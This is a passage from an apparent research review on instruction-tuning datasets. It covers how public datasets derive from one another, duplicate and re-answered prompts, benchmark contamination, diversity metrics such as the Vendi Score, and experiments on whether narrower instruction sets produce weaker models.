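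Li and colleagues attribute the figure for open-instruct-v1 to two paths that reach it from Self-Instruct in their graph, one direct and one through Alpaca. They describe the problem as merging a dataset with its own superset, which would mean that Alpaca contains the Self-Instruct data.

But Taori and colleagues used only the Self-Instruct method to build Alpaca and did not copy the Self-Instruct data. Two models that write thousands of tasks from the same seeds will rarely produce identical instructions with identical answers. The duplicates may well be real, but the 46.48% must have another main cause, such as repeated rows within the Self-Instruct data or a second copy of that data.

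The paper's other worked example, on Fast-Math-R1-SFT, has a similar flaw because it relies on the mistaken description of Light-R1-SFTData as a superset of OpenR1-Math-220k. Li and colleagues report 5.30% redundancy for Fast-Math, although its builders had removed duplicates before releasing it. The paper does not specify exactly which rows were compared to calculate this rate, so it is hard to tell whether the builders missed some duplicates or the rate measures something else.

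### Re-answered prompts

Exact matching also misses old prompts paired with new answers, the kind of reuse that matters most here. The 83 starting datasets include both Alpaca and *Alpaca-gpt4*, which share all their instructions. Merging the two gives 104,000 rows but only 52,000 distinct instructions. A search for exact duplicates would find hardly any of this repetition because the answers differ.

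In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three teacher models answer the same 250,333 English instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. This produced three datasets with 750,999 rows in total. Two older datasets in their comparison, with about 454,000 rows each, take their instructions from the same conversations, bringing the total to nearly 1.7 million rows from one pool of instructions. Ichinose and colleagues needed to keep the instructions fixed because they were testing a new way of generating responses. But someone who later combines these datasets for variety will get much less of it than the row count suggests.

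The rates that Li and colleagues report therefore probably understate how often instructions repeat. They do not publish a rate for instructions alone, and the closest figures come from their own collection, which they assembled from 31 root datasets. They began with about 8.7 million rows, removed very long, very short and non-English items, and then removed questions that were identical or nearly so. This left 570,000 rows, or 6.6%. They do not report how many rows each step removed, so repeated questions could account for anywhere from a modest to a very large share of the reduction.

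ATLAS avoids this problem because Huang and colleagues matched questions regardless of their answers. No comparable count exists for general instructions, which vary more in wording and often have no single correct answer to help identify a rewritten version.

### How test items spread

If a builder includes benchmark questions in a training dataset, anyone who reuses that dataset may inherit them without knowing it. A model trained on those questions can then score well on the benchmark by reproducing memorized answers.

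Li and colleagues looked for exact copies of benchmark questions, ignoring the answers. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, was the most widely copied. They found 3,502 of its 4,406 problems (79.48%) in the DeepScaleR dataset and 2,554 (57.97%) in Big-Math-RL-Verified, both of which use Omni-MATH as a direct source. Caco-1.3M draws on these two datasets and contains 1,672 of the problems (37.95%), although its builders did not add Omni-MATH themselves.

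These percentages are shares of the benchmark, not of the training data. The 1,672 problems are only about 0.13% of the 1.3 million rows in Caco-1.3M, far too few to notice by browsing but enough to make a score on Omni-MATH hard to interpret.

The number of test questions can fall each time one dataset draws on another. Open-Platypus contains 564 of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a benchmark of university-level problems that require theorems. OpenHermes-2.5, which draws on Open-Platypus, contains 498, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which draws on OpenHermes-2.5, contains 371. Filtering or sampling probably removed some of the questions.

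A path in the graph from a benchmark to a dataset does not prove that the dataset contains any of the benchmark's test items. Li and colleagues count 19 contaminated datasets but give leakage rates for only 15. They also show paths from TheoremQA to datasets for which they give no rate, including DeepMath-103K, which its builders describe as decontaminated.

A match also doesn't prove that the item reached the dataset by the path shown in the graph. Li and colleagues found 214 Omni-MATH problems in Fast-Math-R1-SFT and attribute them to Light-R1-SFTData, where they found only 122. Unless differences in formatting hid some matches, at least 92 must have come from elsewhere, most likely from OpenR1-Math-220k. That dataset is built on NuminaMath, which, like Omni-MATH, includes collected olympiad problems, so the same problem can end up in a training dataset and a benchmark without anyone copying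 it from one to the other.

Huang and colleagues compared their datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and counted pairs of questions with an embedding similarity of at least 90%. They found 36,148 leaked instances across the datasets, though a problem that appears in several datasets may count several times. The total may also miss some leaks, because they saw many cases at around 80% similarity, especially where someone had changed a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one.

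Some overlaps between training data and benchmarks cannot be leakage in the usual sense, because the training data is older than the test. DeepMath-103K has a problem about 1,997 real numbers that also appears, almost unchanged, in the BeyondAIME benchmark. Big-Math and IMO-AnswerBench share an olympiad problem about a game on nine cells, though one version adds a genie and uses a specific number. Both training datasets came out in the spring of 2025, before BeyondAIME in June and IMO-AnswerBench in November. Benchmark builders evidently draw on the same stock of competition problems as training dataset builders. Even if a builder removes all known test items, the data can still turn out to be contaminated when the next benchmark appears.

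Benchmark contamination also affects the lineage studies. The *OpenDataArena* leaderboard includes Omni-MATH and version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which ranks first in mathematics on that leaderboard for two base models, contains 28.94% of the Omni-MATH problems and 44.55% of the LiveCodeBench questions that Li and colleagues checked. Because the Shanghai researchers chose their starting datasets by leaderboard rank, they were more likely to pick contaminated ones.

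Li and colleagues recommend that dataset builders strictly exclude benchmark questions. But the 31 root datasets behind their collection include HARP, which Huang and colleagues treat as a benchmark, and a set of AIME problems that goes up to 2024.

### Gaps in the lineage graphs

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their graph misses any source that builders did not disclose. Such omissions do occur; Huang and colleagues found two smaller collections that later builders had reused without clear attribution.

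Several of the 31 datasets listed as roots may not be roots. The name openr1_hard strongly suggests a selection from OpenR1, and GPT4-LLM-Cleaned is a filtered version of GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions. Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT is also listed as a root, but the same paper puts it among the datasets with the most overlap between their sources, which is impossible if it has no sources. Some datasets counted as original are therefore derived, and the graph understates how much they share.

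Agents can make datasets appear to share more sources than they do if they mistake a dataset that the builders merely discuss for one that they used. Li and colleagues send uncertain links to human reviewers, but this doesn't catch mistakes that an agent is confident about. They do not report how often the finished links are correct, which they could have estimated by checking a random sample by hand. ATLAS has less of this problem because people judged the uncertain matches, but that work is slow. Huang and colleagues could trace some branches only back to datasets from around 2014, partly because older papers and files are disappearing.

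All three studies also selected well-known datasets. Popular datasets may overlap more than the rest, because builders tend to combine datasets that have already worked. Obscure datasets could be more original or just minor variations on the popular ones. This selection hardly matters to someone training a model on the best-known public data, but it means the figures are not reliable estimates for all datasets on Hugging Face.

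None of the studies covers the private post-training data of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies can pay experts to write new problems and may have access to users' conversations, but they can also reuse public datasets or have their own models rewrite old prompts. The public graphs don't show how much they do of each.

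## How can the effective range of a dataset be measured?

The number of distinct tasks in a dataset depends on when two instructions are considered the same. "A train covers 180 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" and "A cyclist rides 45 km in 3 hours. What is her average speed?" are different texts, but anyone who can solve one can solve the other. Researchers' definitions of sameness range from identical characters to similar effects on a model in training, and the choice of definition changes how large the effective instruction space appears.

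### When two instructions count as the same

The strictest test is exact hashing, which the lineage studies used to find identical texts. Replacing "covers" with "travels" in the train question changes the hash, so the test no longer detects the duplicate.

MinHash finds near-duplicates by cutting each text into short overlapping runs and estimating the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. Comparing every pair in full would be slow, so the method applies many hash functions to each text's runs and keeps the smallest value from each function. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value for a given function equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching values estimates that similarity. Li and colleagues used 128 hash functions, runs of eight and a similarity cutoff of 0.7 to remove near-duplicates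 from their collection.

These settings suit long texts better than short ones. In a 200-word prompt, changing one word in the middle leaves 185 of the 193 eight-word runs intact, for a similarity of 0.92. The train question has only six such runs. Changing "covers" to "travels" alters three of them, and the similarity drops to 3/9, or 0.33. Using runs of eight characters instead gives about 0.62, also below the cutoff. The 570,000 instructions that Li and colleagues kept may therefore still include reworded copies of short questions.

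Embedding similarity can detect paraphrases that share few words, but someone has to choose a cutoff. For example, Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, add an item to a training selection only if its cosine similarity to every item already selected is below a fixed threshold. Embeddings also mix topic with task, so the train question may well lie closer to a question about train fares than to the one about the cyclist. The opposite error occurs in technical subjects. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, argue that mathematics and code items can have very similar embeddings yet each contain much unique information.

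Task tags ignore wording, so the train and cyclist questions would probably get the same tag. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model tag each problem in their data with the relevant skills from a list that GPT-4 had extracted from MATH and GSM8K. They calculated the entropy of the skills, which is high when many skills occur about equally often. The result depends on how finely the list divides the skills, and including a kind of problem that is missing from the list doesn't raise a dataset's score.

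The last approach compares what a model would learn from each example. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it pushes the model's parameters. Training on one example lowers the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, so a model learns similar things from examples with similar gradients. Jung and colleagues compute the gradients with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and compress each one to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that approximately preserves the dot products. By this measure, two problems on unrelated topics can count as similar because their solutions follow the same template.

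However, a gradient depends on the response as well as the instruction. If two teacher models answer the same question in different styles, the two examples have different gradients, even though the dataset has gained no new task. Gradients are therefore poor at detecting when a dataset reuses old instructions with new answers.

### From pairs to whole datasets

Scoring items one at a time does not reveal redundancy, because a question that is excellent by itself can add almost nothing to a dataset that already has 49 like it. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) demonstrated this with groups of synthetic texts chosen so that the average influence of their items was almost the same. Some groups came from a single cluster of similar texts and others from as many as 20 clusters. They measured each group's joint influence by comparing a model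 trained with the group to one trained without it. The joint scores varied much more than the averages.

They then selected pretraining data for a model with 400 million parameters. Selecting groups by joint influence improved the model's results on free-form text tasks by 16.9% relative to the starting model, compared with 6.3% for selection by individual scores and 4.7% for random selection. On multiple-choice tasks, the three methods did about equally well.

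Training a model for every candidate group takes a lot of compute, so most measures of diversity instead combine the similarities between items into one number. The best known is the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score*. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which equals the actual number when all species are equally common and is lower when a few dominate. The Vendi Score similarly calculates an effective number of distinct items, allowing for items that are partly alike.

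To calculate it for *n* instructions, one fills an *n* × *n* table with the similarity of every pair, where each instruction has a similarity of 1 to itself, and divides every entry by *n*. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this matrix add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero.

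Suppose a dataset has two instructions about trains and two about poems, and that the trains and the poems have a similarity of 0.

- If the instructions within each pair are identical, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is exp(ln 2) = 2.
- If the similarity within each pair is 0.8, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.45 and (1 − 0.8)/4 = 0.05, each occurring twice. The sum in the exponent is 1.018, and the score is about 2.77.
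- If all four are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 0.25 and the score is 4.

A builder can raise a dataset's Vendi Score somewhat just by rewording instructions, because a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.8 to the original still counts as a fraction of a new item. Exact copies add nothing, so merging several teacher models' answers to the same prompts leaves the instructions' score unchanged.

Uneven copying lowers a dataset's Vendi Score even when no task disappears. A dataset of two unrelated instructions scores 2 if they are equally common, but only 1.38 if one makes up 90% of the rows. A drop in the score can therefore mean that the dataset has lost tasks or that its rows are less evenly spread across tasks.

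*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) defines a family of scores whose order sets how much weight rare items get. The original Vendi Score has order 1. Lower orders give rare items more weight, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. For the 90/10 dataset, the score is 1.6 at order 0.5 and 1.11 at infinite order.

Vendi Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, because the order, the embedding model and the arithmetic can differ. Yang and colleagues use order 0.5 and report scores in the tens of millions for datasets of 10,000 items, although a Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of items. For one instruction repeated 10,000 times, they report about 10,800, but the correct score is 1. They probably left out the division by *n*, the number of items. This would not affect their rankings, since all their datasets are the same size.

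Sample size can also affect the Vendi score, which researchers often calculate on fewer than 10,000 items because the full similarity matrix is so large. According to *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024), samples of this size are enough when the similarity function has a limited number of dimensions, but the score had not stabilized at this size with a Gaussian similarity function. Cosine similarity between embeddings has limited dimensions, so it avoids this problem, but the score then cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, however many tasks the dataset contains.

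Centroid distance is a simpler measure. One averages all the embeddings to find the centre μ of the dataset, then subtracts the average cosine similarity between the items and the centre from 1:

centroid distance = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ cos(*x*ᵢ, μ).

For the trains and poems, this measure is 0.29 when the items in each pair are identical and 0.33 when their similarity is 0.8. If the embeddings all have length 1, it depends only on the average similarity between items, which makes it insensitive in large, varied datasets. It rises only from 0.90 for a hundred unrelated instructions to 0.97 for a thousand, while the Vendi Score rises from 100 to 1,000.

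### Scores for public datasets

Li and colleagues calculated both measures for eight existing datasets and for the collection they sampled from root datasets. They embedded only the instructions, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B with 4,096 dimensions, so differences between teachers do not directly affect the results.

| Dataset | Rows | Vendi Score | Centroid distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection sampled from root datasets | 570,000 | 452 | 0.639 |
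| OpenHermes-2.5 | 615,000 | 438 | 0.627 |
| Hercules v1.0 | 463,000 | 397 | 0.612 |
| tulu-3-sft-mixture | 939,000 | 376 | 0.617 |
| MegaScience | 1.2 million | 374 | 0.615 |
| TextbookReasoning | 651,000 | 284 | 0.560 |
| OmniThought-0528 | 301,000 | 163 | 0.514 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 133 | 0.497 |
| MiroMind-M1-SFT | 719,000 | 109 | 0.460 |

A dataset's size is a poor guide to its diversity. OpenThoughts3 has about twice as many rows as OpenHermes-2.5 but less than a third of its Vendi Score. The two diversity measures rank the datasets almost identically, but they use the same embeddings, so neither independently confirms the other.

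Subject matter probably explains much of the spread. MiroMind-M1-SFT, which scores lowest, contains only mathematics, and OpenThoughts3 concentrates on mathematics, code and science. OpenHermes-2.5 and tulu-3-sft-mixture cover these subjects but also include general requests. Embedding models place mathematics questions close together, so a dataset containing only such questions must score low, even if people wrote every one from scratch.

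This effect can be large. Friedman and Dieng proved that when a dataset has completely unrelated parts, its Vendi Score is the weighted geometric mean of the parts' scores, multiplied by the effective number of parts. If four equally large datasets on completely unrelated subjects each had MiroMind-M1-SFT's score of 109, their combined score would be 4 × 109 = 436. That is almost exactly the score of OpenHermes-2.5, although no single subject has become more diverse. Real subjects overlap somewhat in their embeddings, so the actual gain would be smaller.

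A low score is therefore not evidence that derivation has narrowed a dataset. The scores also match the lineage graph only loosely. OpenHermes-2.5 has 19 direct sources, yet it scores within about 3% of the collection built only from roots. Tulu-3-sft-mixture has a depth of eight, the second highest that Li and colleagues list, yet it scores nearly three times as high as OpenThoughts3.

### Coverage needs a target

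Diversity describes a dataset by itself, while coverage describes how well it matches a chosen set of tasks. A dataset of poems, recipes and tax questions is diverse but covers none of a geometry exam, and a mathematics dataset with a low Vendi Score could cover all of it. Friedman and Dieng designed their score to work without a reference set, and they recommend pairing it with a measure of quality, since random noise can also score high.

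Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, tried to measure coverage directly. They reduced the embeddings of a pool of two million instructions to a two-dimensional map and divided the map into a grid of 500 × 500 cells. A dataset's coverage is the number of cells its instructions occupy. They also estimated the depth of each instruction, or how much a model can learn from it. This estimate combines the drop in loss per token after fine-tuning with the number of skills the instruction requires, and ranks each instruction against its neighbours on the map.

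Wu and colleagues then drew 36 subsets of 20,000 instructions, varying coverage and depth separately, and fine-tuned a model on each. They fitted the equation

log *L* = β₀ + β₁ log(depth) + β₂ log(coverage),

where *L* is the model's loss on held-out instructions. Both factors were associated with lower loss, and together they explained more than 70% of its variance.

However, the held-out instructions were a random 20% of the same pool. This gives an advantage to a subset that spreads across more of the pool's map, and the result might not carry over to tasks that the pool lacks. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the embedding model and the reduction to two dimensions may introduce errors.

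*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the lineage study, measures a training dataset against an explicit target set of features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. A second model picks out the features relevant to a task. The relevant features that a large reference dataset activates are the target, and Feature Activation Coverage is the share of them that the training dataset also activates. If the reference activates 200 relevant features and the training data activates 150 of those, coverage is 75%.

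Unlike a diversity score, this measure can show what is missing. But a feature counts as covered as soon as one example activates it strongly enough, so a dataset with a single relevant example scores the same on that feature as one with thousands. If the reference dataset comes from the same lineage as the training data, both may lack the same tasks, which would make coverage look better than it is.

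### How well the measures predict performance

To find out which kinds of diversity matter, researchers have trained models on many datasets and checked whether datasets that score higher on a diversity measure produce better models. The two largest comparisons each introduced a new measure.

Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 items each, mostly by selecting in different ways from a combined pool of three chat datasets. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 judge the resulting models' answers. Existing measures failed in different ways. Total distance between items barely changed when a dataset contained many duplicates, because the distances between far-apart items dominated the sum. Distance to the nearest neighbour was too sensitive to duplicates, falling to almost zero as soon as every item had one copy.

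Their own measure, NovelSum, is a compromise. It adds up the novelty of all the items, where the novelty of item *i* is

*v*ᵢ = Σ σⱼ^0.5 · *d*ᵢⱼ / *r*ᵢⱼ.

The sum runs over all other items *j*. The term *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of *i* and *j*, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i*, so the nearest item gets full weight, the second nearest half and the third nearest a third. The factor σⱼ is larger where the original pool is crowded, so small differences count for more in dense areas such as mathematics and code.

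Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi, the Vendi Score of the compressed gradients, in more than 300 training runs. For both mathematics and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they had one model generate a pool of 1.5 million examples. They trained small models on subsets with different levels of diversity, then tested each model on seven benchmarks that differed from the seed data.

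The table gives the correlation between each measure and model performance, where 1 is a perfect match. Jung and colleagues' figures are rank correlations for subsets of 100,000 examples. Yang and colleagues' figures are the average of a rank correlation and an ordinary correlation.

| Measure | Chat, LLaMA-3-8B | Chat, Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | – | – |
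| G-Vendi | – | – | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Cosine distance between items | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of skill tags | – | – | 0.81 | – |
| Closeness to the original pool (facility location) | 0.77 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 | – | – |

The Vendi Score of embeddings, which Li and colleagues used, is a moderately good predictor in all four settings. Vocabulary variety is at best useless as a predictor. The two new measures do best, but each team evaluated only its own, so they have not been compared directly. *Less is Enough* also reports a correlation of 0.95 between the measure it introduces, Feature Activation Coverage, and task performance.

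The correlation of 0.97 probably overstates how good a measure NovelSum is. Nearly half of the datasets in the LLaMA experiment contained deliberate duplicates, in the extreme case a single instruction repeated 10,000 times, and a measure can achieve a high correlation partly by detecting such obvious cases. NovelSum is also sensitive to its settings, as raising the exponent on σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced the correlation from 0.97 to 0.76. The result for Qwen is more reassuring, although it is based on only 25 datasets.

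Jung and colleagues also constructed a case in which an embedding-based score ranks two datasets in the wrong order. They generated one mathematics dataset from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of imaginary people, used to vary the topics), and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 examples from each, the Vendi Score of the embeddings was higher for the dataset with many personas, at 24.5 against 22.0. G-Vendi was higher for the dataset with many seed problems, at 63.2 against 51.9, and training on that dataset produced a much better model. Datasets made mostly by rewriting often resemble the one with few seed problems and many personas.

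The researchers measured all of these correlations on datasets they had made as similar as possible in quality. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi alone is not enough to compare two datasets produced in completely different ways. The same caution applies to the public datasets in the table, which differ in subject, size and teacher. OpenHermes-2.5 has more than three times the Vendi Score of OpenThoughts3, but that is no reason to expect it to train a better mathematics model.

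## Does a narrower set of instructions make a worse model?

Training on only a few kinds of task makes a model worse at following unfamiliar instructions. But within a single subject, a model can do very well after training on a small or repetitive set of questions, and some of the datasets that produce the best mathematics models have low diversity scores. The harm from narrowing therefore depends on which instructions disappear and what people later use the model for.

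An ideal experiment would change the number of distinct instructions while keeping the number of examples, the amount of training and the quality of the responses the same. Researchers rarely manage this with real data, because new instructions usually come with different responses.

### Learning to follow new instructions

*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024; a different team from the one behind *Verbalized Sampling*) has the cleanest experiment. It trained small GPT-2 models on an artificial task, applying replacement rules to strings of letters. Given the rule "aa → bac" and the string "caaba", for example, the model should write "cbacba". The rule stands in for the instruction. Every training set had a million examples, so a set with more rules had fewer examples of each rule.

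Models trained on more than 1,000 rules applied new ones well, but models trained on fewer than 300 never learned to, even with thousands of examples of each rule. A million examples could therefore be enough or nearly useless, depending on how many distinct rules they covered.

Zhang and colleagues also made some rules much more common than others, as can happen when a builder merges overlapping datasets. This hardly affected accuracy on new rules when there were 10,000 or more distinct rules, but with 1,000, accuracy dropped sharply once many of the rules had become very rare.

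A further test used only rules with a particular pattern, such as runs of repeated letters. Models trained on one heavily restricted pattern failed on less restricted rules. Combining three patterns helped, but models trained on 500 or fewer rules still did not generalize. Similarly, Jung and colleagues found that adding personas did not make up for having few seed problems.

The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 don't apply directly to today's models, because they come from tiny networks that had presumably learned only this task. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a huge range of tasks. But the effect went in the same direction in Mistral-7B, a pretrained model fine-tuned to apply rules of algebra. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules made it better at applying unfamiliar ones.

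### Adding other kinds of task

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model for writing programs. After training on 20,000 synthetic coding examples, it averaged 64.2% on four coding tests. When they replaced 2,000 of those examples with general instructions from Alpaca, the average rose to 67.1%, slightly better than the 66.4% they got from 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 examples gave only 64.5%, so most of the benefit disappeared when the coding share became too small.

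Alpaca's answers came from an older OpenAI model and had nothing to do with programming, so better responses probably don't explain the gain. The gain is small, though. On HumanEval, one of the four tests, the score rose from 62.2% to 68.3%, which is ten more problems solved out of 164.

The same researchers found a much larger effect when they trained Mistral-7B as a general assistant. They replaced some of UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems, with OpenOrca, which covers a wider range of tasks. The table shows IF-Eval, a test of how precisely a model follows instructions, separately from the average of the other benchmarks.

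| Training examples | IF-Eval | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract + 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract + 20,000 OpenOrca | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Quadrupling the UltraInteract data raised scores on the other benchmarks by about four points but did not improve IF-Eval scores. Replacing a quarter of the larger set with OpenOrca raised IF-Eval by almost 18 points and left the rest nearly unchanged. Tests of only mathematics, code and knowledge would have missed the main difference between the two 80,000-example models. OpenOrca's responses also differ in style, which may account for part of the IF-Eval gain.

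### Repeating a small set of examples

Experiments with long reasoning traces seem to show the opposite. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared training once on many examples with training repeatedly on a few. They drew random subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples from the Dolci fine-tuning data and trained three base models. Every run in the table used 51,200 updates with one example per update, so only the mix of repetition and new examples varied. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

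| Passes over the data | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well after 128 passes over 400 examples as after one pass over 51,200, even though the learning rate was chosen because it worked best for the single pass. The two Qwen models also improved with repetition, but they got worse again when the number of examples became very small.

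Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its reasoning within the 30,000-token limit. An attempt that reaches the limit without an answer gets no credit. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its attempts after the single pass, compared with 99% after 16 passes over 3,200 examples. The share of finished attempts that were correct was about the same, at 43% and 41% respectively. The single-pass model probably finished mainly the easier questions, so the model trained for 16 passes may still reason somewhat better. Even so, a model can learn to end its reasoning with an answer without seeing many different questions.

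The experiment also shows that new questions can help. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. With the same number of updates, 16 passes over 1,600 examples gave an average of 35.5%, while 32 passes over 800 examples gave 30.1%. Once the model had seen each example often enough, doubling the number of examples helped more than repeating them further. More examples helped much less when the teacher was Qwen3-0.6B. With 16 passes, going from 400 to 1,600 examples left the average at about 21%, whereas with the stronger teacher it rose from 26.1% to 35.5%.

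Dolci includes mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and conversation, and a random sample of 400 examples keeps roughly the same mix. The experiment therefore reduced the number of examples without removing whole kinds of task, which a biased filter can do. Kopiczko and colleagues also checked for lost knowledge using MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Repeating 200 examples reduced MMLU scores less than a single pass over a larger dataset with the same number of updates. But MMLU does not measure whether the model became worse at following unusual instructions.

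### One source or many

Dataset builders must also decide how many collections to take questions from. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to design the OpenThoughts3 dataset. For each design, they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and tested the model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write the responses, except when they tested another teacher model.

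They found that taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than taking them from the best eight or 16. This is useful advice for people building datasets but weak evidence against breadth. The sources differed greatly in quality, with average mathematics scores from 38.6% to 58.8% across the mathematics sources, so using more of them also meant using worse ones. A single source can also be broad, as with NuminaMath, which counts as one source here despite its mixed origins.

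Derived sources did not produce worse models in these tests. A model trained on OpenMathInstruct-2's model-generated questions scored 58.8% in mathematics, and one trained on NuminaMath's questions scored 58.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Across their sources, Guha and colleagues found no clear advantage for either human-written or synthetic questions.

Guha and colleagues also had the teacher answer the same question several times. This let them enlarge a source at least 16-fold, and the larger datasets produced significantly better models. If every question in OpenThoughts3 had 16 answers, its 1.2 million examples would contain only 75,000 questions. Repeated questions would help explain why the dataset had such a low Vendi Score in the comparison by Li and colleagues, which considered only the instructions. Yet the model trained on OpenThoughts3 solved 53% of AIME 2025,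 about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

Several answers to one question can teach a model different ways to solve it, which an exact copy cannot. Measures of instruction diversity don't capture this benefit.

### Diversity and leaderboard rank

*OpenDataArena* compared public datasets on a much larger scale. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on more than 120 datasets, using standard settings for each type of model and data, and tested the resulting models on 22 benchmarks.

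AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, the large collection with 19 direct sources, ranked first in mathematics on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Training on it raised Qwen's average by 37.7 points, to 77.4, and Llama's by 58.5 points, to 74.5. In code, it ranked second on one model and third on the other. The researchers attribute its success to its broad contents and suggest that training on code helps with mathematics.

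The ranking alone cannot establish that, partly because the collection contains many problems from Omni-MATH, one of the benchmarks. A mathematics-only dataset from the same series, AM-Thinking-Math, also ranked first in mathematics in a separate comparison of 23 datasets on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so a dataset evidently doesn't need code or general questions to lead in mathematics.

Response properties predicted performance better than instruction difficulty did. In mathematics, the rank correlation between average response length and model performance was 0.81, whereas instruction complexity had almost no relation to performance. Instruction clarity was negatively correlated with mathematics scores (−0.51). Response length was also negatively correlated with coding performance (−0.29), so it is not a general sign of quality. In mathematics, length probably also reflects which model wrote the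 responses, because reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write much longer solutions than older models.

These correlations are consistent with the common practice of having a better teacher model answer existing questions. They have little bearing on the breadth of a dataset's instructions, because the published scoring metrics rate each example separately and do not measure how much those instructions differ from each other.

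Five datasets still allow a rough comparison because they are in the list of 23 and Li and colleagues calculated their Vendi Scores. Each cell gives the rank on Qwen2.5, then on Qwen3, where 1 is best.

| Dataset | Vendi Score | Mathematics rank | General rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hercules v1.0 | 397 | 22, 19 | 14, 17 |
| tulu-3-sft-mixture | 376 | 18, 18 | 8, 13 |
| MegaScience | 374 | 10, 11 | 2, 11 |
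| OmniThought-0528 | 163 | 2, 2 | 23, 15 |
| MiroMind-M1-SFT | 109 | 3, 3 | 19, 5 |

The two least diverse datasets produced by far the best mathematics models. With Qwen2.5, they did worse than the other three on general benchmarks, which is consistent with narrow training limiting a model. With Qwen3, though, the mathematics-only MiroMind-M1-SFT ranked best of the five on general benchmarks. Five datasets with different teachers and subjects are not enough to establish whether narrower instructions make a worse model, but they do show that a single diversity score is a poor way to choose training data.

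Rankings outside mathematics were also unstable. Across the 23 datasets, ranks on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had a correlation of 0.90 for mathematics but −0.32 for general skills. A dataset that improves general skills in one model may therefore do little for its successor.

*OpenDataArena* also reports that very small datasets can perform poorly, which seems to contradict the repetition experiment. LIMO, a set of 817 selected problems, did not match the performance of large datasets, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score. But the researchers trained on each dataset for three passes, so a model training on LIMO saw about 2,450 examples, counting repeats, compared with 51,200 in the longest runs by Kopiczko and colleagues. LIMO's developers used 15 passes. The poor results may come from too little training as much as from too few questions.

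### Bringing back neglected questions

For reinforcement learning, the closest thing to a test of adding neglected questions is an experiment with a dataset called DAPO++. Huang and colleagues made DAPO++ by replacing the leaked benchmark items in DAPO-Math-17k, a popular set of about 17,000 problems, with problems from Stack Exchange. They trained two Qwen3 base models on DAPO++ and on decontaminated versions of five existing datasets, then averaged the scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

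| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| DAPO++ | 15.7 | 29.6 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 15.0 | 29.3 |
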